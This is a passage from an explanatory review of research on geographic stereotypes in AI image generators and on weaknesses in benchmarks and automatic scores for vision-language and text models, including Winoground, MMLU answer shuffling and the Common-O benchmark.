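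People were more likely than outsiders to accept real photographs from their own region as representative, including plain ones with few local features. The pattern was mixed for generated images, but outsiders more often accepted stereotypes, such as rural scenes and rudimentary buildings for Africa and Southeast Asia. In a follow-up survey, one respondent in Europe reported looking for houses that "were not developed" when judging African scenes, and one in Southeast Asia expected European places to be "classy or elegant." Others searched Google for comparison, which could bring in stereotypes from the web.

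Annotators also disagreed about what counts as a given object. People in Southeast Asia rejected some generated storefronts that people elsewhere accepted, and people in Africa did the same with cooking pots. Annotators agreed even less about which image was more appealing. Some preferred newer, more colorful objects to worn ones, so optimizing a generator for appeal could make its images less true to life.

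These disagreements particularly undermine CLIPScore, an automatic score that researchers had used with a region's name to measure how well an image represents that region. Generated images of Africa and Southeast Asia, which were often strongly stereotyped, scored two to five points higher than real photographs. Stereotypes therefore seem to raise the score, and Hall and colleagues advised researchers to avoid it or use it with caution. CLIPScore was much better at the simpler task of detecting whether the object was present.

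The study also found that Inceptionv3, the older vision model used to compute precision and coverage in *DIG In*, matched people's judgments of similarity less well than two newer models did. The gaps *DIG In* reported in 2023 might look different with better embeddings, though the stereotyped cars and stoves were visible in the images without any score.

The main weakness is that only one annotator from each region judged each item, so a disagreement about a single picture could reflect personal taste as easily as geography. Patterns over thousands of pictures are more reliable, but they still rely on 60 people to represent three very large regions. The researchers recommended recruiting several annotators per region, both inside and outside the place in question, and reporting disagreements instead of resolving them by majority vote.

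### Variety by default and on request

An image generator may draw only wooden tables when asked for "a table" but draw a glass one well when asked for it. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) separates the ability to vary images without being asked from the ability to draw a requested variation, using a method that needs no reference photographs. Ross was second of the seven authors.

A vision-language model rates how strongly each image shows each possible attribute. An attribute's score is its average rating minus the average rating of the alternatives. If images of tables average 0.8 for wood, 0.3 for metal and 0.1 for glass, the scores are 0.6, −0.15 and −0.45. The "Does-It" metric is 1 minus the average absolute value of these scores, which gives 0.6 here. Perfectly balanced images would score 1. The "Can-It" metric uses the same attribute score, but for prompts that name the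 attribute, so a higher value means the image generator follows the request better.

| Model | Parameters | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion 2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int (proprietary) | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| Latent diffusion 3.5 Large | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

Teotia and colleagues concluded that larger models are less diverse by default but better at following explicit requests. The pattern is suggestive, but they tested only four models, which differ in more than size. The Does-It scores differ by at most 0.030, which is less than the 0.037 change in Flow-Int's score from adjusting a single setting that controls how closely it follows the prompt.

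The result on training data is stronger. For a version of Flow-Int trained on a known dataset, the attribute scores of the training images and the generated images correlated at 0.85, so most of the model's defaults seem to follow its data. Some did not. Flying birds, for example, were fairly common in training but rare in the output, so adding more varied images may not always be enough. The study left out images of people and did not compare regions.

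### Do newer image generators have the same problems?

The broadest recent evidence on geography comes from *GeoDiv*, by Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026). They used FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 160,000 images of 10 kinds of objects and scenes in 16 countries. Ross was not involved, but the study builds on her work with Hall and is meant to avoid that work's dependence on reference photographs. Language models write questions about each subject, such as what a house is made of, and a vision-language model answers them for every image. The diversity score is 0 if every image gets the same answer and 1 if the answers are evenly spread.

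The vision-language model also rated how wealthy each scene looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Images for India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31, while those for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom averaged 3.53. Of the images of cars in Nigeria, 77% had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85% of those for the United States had a paved one. FLUX.1 showed a smaller divide because it made nearly everything look polished and well maintained.

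Newer models did not produce more varied images. For variety in the main subject's appearance, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.51, FLUX.1 scored 0.42 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.40, compared with 0.60 for real GeoDE photographs. This fits the earlier finding in *DIG In* that a newer model was less representative.

Comparing countries also reveals differences that a regional label hides. *DIG In* had grouped Egypt and Nigeria under "Africa," but Egypt was the most diversely depicted of the 16 countries, while Nigeria was among those that looked poorest.

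Countries do differ in wealth, so a lower wealth rating is not an error in itself. Without reference photographs as a standard, Basu and colleagues chose the full range of living conditions as their ideal, which is a judgment about what generators should show. Their ratings also depend on another AI model, whose wealth ratings correlated fairly well with those of local people (0.76). But the researchers could not recruit annotators in Nigeria, so no one there checked one of the study's most striking results.

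In a smaller study, *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026) tested OpenAI's image generators from DALL·E 2 to GPT Image 1.5 (December 2025) by requesting an image of Vienna 30 times from each. The images repeatedly showed the same or similar landmarks, and those from older models were sometimes more varied than those from newer ones, despite their lower quality. The study tested only one city, but it shows that repetition is not limited to poorer countries or open models.

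## What has she found wrong with tests of AI models?

Researchers compare AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Since 2022, Ross and her colleagues at FAIR have found several cases in which a good score was misleading. Models that were good at matching captions to pictures failed when the captions differed only in word order. Some automatic scores for generated images relied on questions that a program could mostly answer without the picture, and part of the accuracy on a popular multiple-choice test came from lucky guesses. Her own benchmarks have weaknesses too, and newer models have made up much of the gap on the earliest one.

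### Winoground

A model can match many captions to the right pictures just by recognizing the objects they name. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models also understand how the words fit together, using pairs of captions that contain the same words in a different order. Ross and Tristan Thrush contributed equally to the study. Four specialists wrote the captions and chose matching pictures from Getty Images, producing 400 items, each with two captions and two pictures.

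In one item, the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants." The model receives one caption and one picture at a time, and gives each of the four combinations a number for how well they match. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Caption | Picture of plants around a bulb | Picture of a bulb around plants |
|---|---|---|
| "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | 0.30 | 0.32 |
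| "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The text score is 1 if the right caption gets the higher number for both pictures. Here it is 1, because 0.30 is more than 0.25 and 0.35 is more than 0.32. The image score is 1 if the right picture gets the higher number for both captions. Here it is 0, because the model gives the higher number to the picture of a bulb around plants even for the caption about plants around a bulb. The group score is 1 only if both other scores are 1, so it is also 0.

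A model that picked its numbers at random would get each comparison right half the time. The text and image scores each require two independent comparisons to be right, so chance on each is ½ × ½, or 25%. The group score requires both correct combinations to outrank both wrong ones. There are six possible pairs among the four combinations, each equally likely to rank highest, so chance is 1/6, or 16.7%.

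The team tested 12 models, some in several versions. The table shows some of the results, as percentages:

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| VinVL | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| FLAVA | 32.3 | 20.5 | 14.3 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| VisualBERT | 15.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

No model beat chance on the image or group score. A model can do worse than chance by favoring one picture regardless of the caption, as in the lightbulb example. Thrush and colleagues saw signs of this with pairs of pictures from the same photo series, on which most models had a group score of zero.

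Some items require more than an understanding of word order. In *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022), Diwan, Berry and colleagues labeled all 400 items and found pictures whose crucial object was tiny or blurred, awkwardly worded captions, and questions that depended on outside knowledge. One item requires the model to read the French words for hot and cold. In others, a caption fits both pictures reasonably well, so the right answer is clear only to someone who sees both captions and both pictures together. Other items are arguably too easy, because the rearranged words form an idiom such as "fishing for compliments." According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% of the items need complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual text.

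Diwan and colleagues were left with 171 items that test word order cleanly. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports group scores on these items of 9.4% for CLIP, and 11.7% and 15.2% for two versions of SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind. All three scores are below chance, so the flawed items do not explain the original result.

Models that can also generate text do much better. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, report a group score of 69.75% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with 58.75% for the best earlier system. They also argue that the group score is too strict, and propose adding up the numbers for each way of pairing the captions with the pictures and passing the model if the right pairing has the higher total. In the lightbulb example, the right pairing totals 0.65 and the wrong one 0.57, so the model would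 pass. GPT-4.1 scores 91.38% by this measure, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the first result above the human score of 85.5%.

That comparison favors the model. Random guessing scores 50% under the new measure, which also uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one picture. The crowdworkers couldn't use that fact, because they saw one caption and one picture at a time and said whether they matched. Thrush and colleagues expected people to do substantially better if they saw the whole item. It is fairer to compare GPT-4.1's 69.75% with the crowdworkers' 85.5%, which still puts the model behind.

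GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and newer models may well have closed the gap. They can't always be tested the same way, because the method needs the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 because GPT-5 did not provide those probabilities at the time.

### Scores for generated images

Researchers who study image generators need to know whether each picture matches its prompt. They often have too many pictures to check by hand, so many use an automatic score, as *DIG In* did with CLIPScore. In *What makes a good metric?*, Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024) set out some minimum requirements for such a score. It should respond to both the prompt and the picture, and a model should not be able to do well on it through a known shortcut. A new score should also beat simple baselines and add something that existing scores lack.

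They tested CLIPScore and three newer scores, TIFA, VPEval and DSG. The newer scores break the prompt into questions. For "the purple dog is laying across a flower bed," a language model might write "is there a dog?" and "is the dog purple?" A second model answers from the picture, and the score is the share of correct answers. VPEval can also use an object detector and a program that reads text in images. DSG gives no credit for the dog's color if the second model found no dog.

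None of the four met every requirement. The most serious problem was the questions. The language model wrote yes-or-no questions whose correct answer was "yes" and, for TIFA and VPEval, multiple-choice questions whose correct answer came first. Models that answer questions about pictures tend to favor those responses. Ross and colleagues pointed out that a short program always answering "yes" or choosing the first option could get a high score without any picture. When they replaced the second model with a language model that could not see the picture, the scores were only slightly lower.

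The scores still depended partly on the pictures, because every score fell sharply when the researchers swapped each picture for a random one. The question-based scores can therefore show when a picture has nothing to do with its prompt, but a high score is weak evidence that the details are right.

Some of the paper's other evidence is less convincing. The question-based scores were generally lower for longer prompts, with correlations as strong as −0.94, but none of the four scores was closely related to what the paper calls visual properties. Ross and colleagues concluded that the scores may make too little use of visual information. However, those properties, which included how concrete the prompt's words were and how easily they brought an image to mind, describe the prompt, so these results provide little evidence about whether a score responds to the picture.

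The number of questions also closely predicted the question-based scores for prompts from COCO, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.97. The paper suggests that the question-writing step might be enough on its own. But the number of questions is the same for every picture made from a prompt, so it cannot show which of two image generators followed that prompt better.

The three question-based scores also correlated fairly strongly with one another, so reporting all three adds less evidence than it seems to. Ross and colleagues suggested including questions whose correct answer is "no," which would make the "yes" shortcut much less useful. Overall, they found that the scores rely more on text than on pictures. Ross's early bias research reached a similar conclusion, that language outweighs vision in joint embeddings.

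### Multiple-choice tests

Ross also worked on two studies of text benchmarks led by Vipul Gupta, then an intern at FAIR. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, 2024) examines MMLU, a test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, each with four possible answers. The researchers shuffled the answers but kept the labels A to D in place, so a correct answer might move from A to C. They did this twice and tested 10 openly available models.

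Their measure is the share of questions a model answers correctly in both the original and a shuffled version, averaged over the two shuffles. Every model scored lower this way than on the original test. The smallest drop was 6.2%, for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B (from 80.3 to 75.3), and the largest was 27.2%, for Falcon 40B (from 54.7 to 39.8). Drops were larger on problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics, ranging from 10.5% to 42.9%.

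These drops may overstate how much accuracy fell on the shuffled test alone, because a model must now be right twice, so the new score can never be higher than the original one. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. To score 80.3 on the original test, it would have to know about 73.7% of the answers and guess a quarter of the rest correctly. It would guess correctly twice in a row only one time in 16, which gives a new score of 75.4, almost exactly what Llama 3 scored. The same calculation for Falcon gives 43.4, so luck could account for about three-quarters of its drop. The rest may be due to sensitivity to answer order.

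The measure is therefore better at removing lucky guesses, which was one of its purposes, than at showing that order matters. It made little difference to the ranking of the 10 models. Only two versions of Mixtral changed places, and they had been 0.2 points apart.

Gupta's other study, *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024), dealt with benchmarks on which most leading models already score highly. The method removes three kinds of questions:

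- **Easy questions.** Seven leading open models all answer correctly with more than 80% confidence. A random tenth of these questions stay in, so that the test can still reveal a future model that fails on them.
- **Questions that models may have seen in training.** All seven models choose the correct answer with more than 80% confidence when they see only the answer options, without the question.
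- **Near-duplicates.** The method groups questions with very similar embeddings and removes half of each group at random.

This cut three benchmarks by 48% on average. The researchers then compared the accuracy of 29 models with their ratings on ChatBot Arena, a site where people choose between models' answers to open-ended requests. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
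|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 0.783 | 0.845 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 0.764 | 0.776 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 0.666 | 0.660 |

The correlation with human preferences clearly improved only for ARC. For MMLU, removing the same number of questions at random gave a correlation of 0.767, just 0.009 lower than careful selection. The reduction in questions is more impressive, since model rankings barely changed even though ARC lost more than two-thirds of its questions.

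Scores also fell after filtering. Qwen2 72B, for example, went from 84.1% to 74.3% on MMLU, and the researchers took such drops as a sign that the benchmarks still had room to distinguish better models. But removing questions that every leading model gets right is bound to lower their scores. It also raises the proportion of questions whose answer key is wrong, a problem the researchers acknowledge but could not fix. Some of the points that models still lose may therefore be due to errors in the test.

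The filter for questions seen in training is also indirect. A model might pick the right option without seeing the question because it memorized the item or because that option looks different from the others. Either is a good reason to remove the question, but only memorization is evidence that the question was in the training data.

### Common-O

Ross's most recent benchmark avoids leaks by using only new pictures. *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) contains about 10,500 examples, each of which gives a model two scenes and requires it to pick out the objects that appear in both. The scenes contain three to seven everyday objects. About 45% of the examples use photographs the researchers took with their phones, and the rest use images from a video game engine.

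In one example, the options were a fish bowl, a white pill bottle, a paintbrush, a candy cane, an orange pill bottle, a lint roller, scissors and "no objects are in common." The correct answer was the two pill bottles and the scissors. Llama 3.2 chose those three but also chose the candy cane and the lint roller.

Accuracy requires exactly the right set of objects, so this answer scores 0 for accuracy. The hallucination rate is the number of wrongly chosen options divided by the total number of options, here 2/8, or 25%. If the model had instead left out the scissors and added nothing, its accuracy would still be 0, but its hallucination rate would drop to 0%.

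"Hallucination" usually means reporting something that isn't there. The formula also counts an object that appears in only one of the two scenes. The candy cane could have been in one of them, in which case the model's mistake was in comparing the scenes.

GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout tied for the best accuracy, at 35%. Ross and colleagues report that models hallucinated at least one object 53% of the time, and two or more up to 23% of the time. On a harder set of 12,600 examples, with eight to 16 objects per scene, no model in the results table, which omits GPT-4o, scored above about 1%. All the models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so these figures do not show how well the models of late 2026 would do.

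The human comparison is limited. Four of the researchers checked 100 random examples, with at least two people on each, and reached 84% agreement. That suggests some items are ambiguous even to people who helped build the benchmark, but it doesn't measure how well outsiders would do on the task.

Ross and colleagues argue that models can recognize objects in a single picture but struggle to reason across two. They cite the same models' scores of 65% to 85% on questions about whether a particular object was in one picture. Those scores are not especially high for yes-or-no questions, and errors add up when a model must get every object right. GPT-4o scored 77% on single pictures. If it judged seven objects independently at that rate, it would get all seven right only about 16% of the time, even with one picture to check. Its 35% on pairs is therefore not clear evidence of a separate problem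 with reasoning.

PerceptionLM 8B was the most accurate model on single pictures, at 85%, but got only 1.9% of the pairs right. It hadn't been trained specifically on multiple images, so the researchers had to join the two pictures into one. Models with that training were about three times as accurate on average, which suggests that comparing scenes is partly a separate skill. Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects.

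Models also tended to do worse when the shared objects were similar to one another. Ross and colleagues suggest that models may rely on which objects usually appear together in their training data. A simpler possible explanation is that similar objects, such as a silver jigger and a gold one, are easy to confuse.

A more recent paper gives further reason to doubt that single pictures are easy for models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are simple for people. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. One question requires counting the coffee mugs in the foreground without steam rising from them, and another, naming the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Extra reasoning helped much less on such questions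 than on text questions.

The 73% is a share of the errors, not a failure rate, and Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed. Their questions also require more than recognizing objects. Current models may well do that easily, but they are still less reliable at counting objects or reading fine details. Common-O tests only whether an object is present, so its single-picture results don't show that perception in general is solved.
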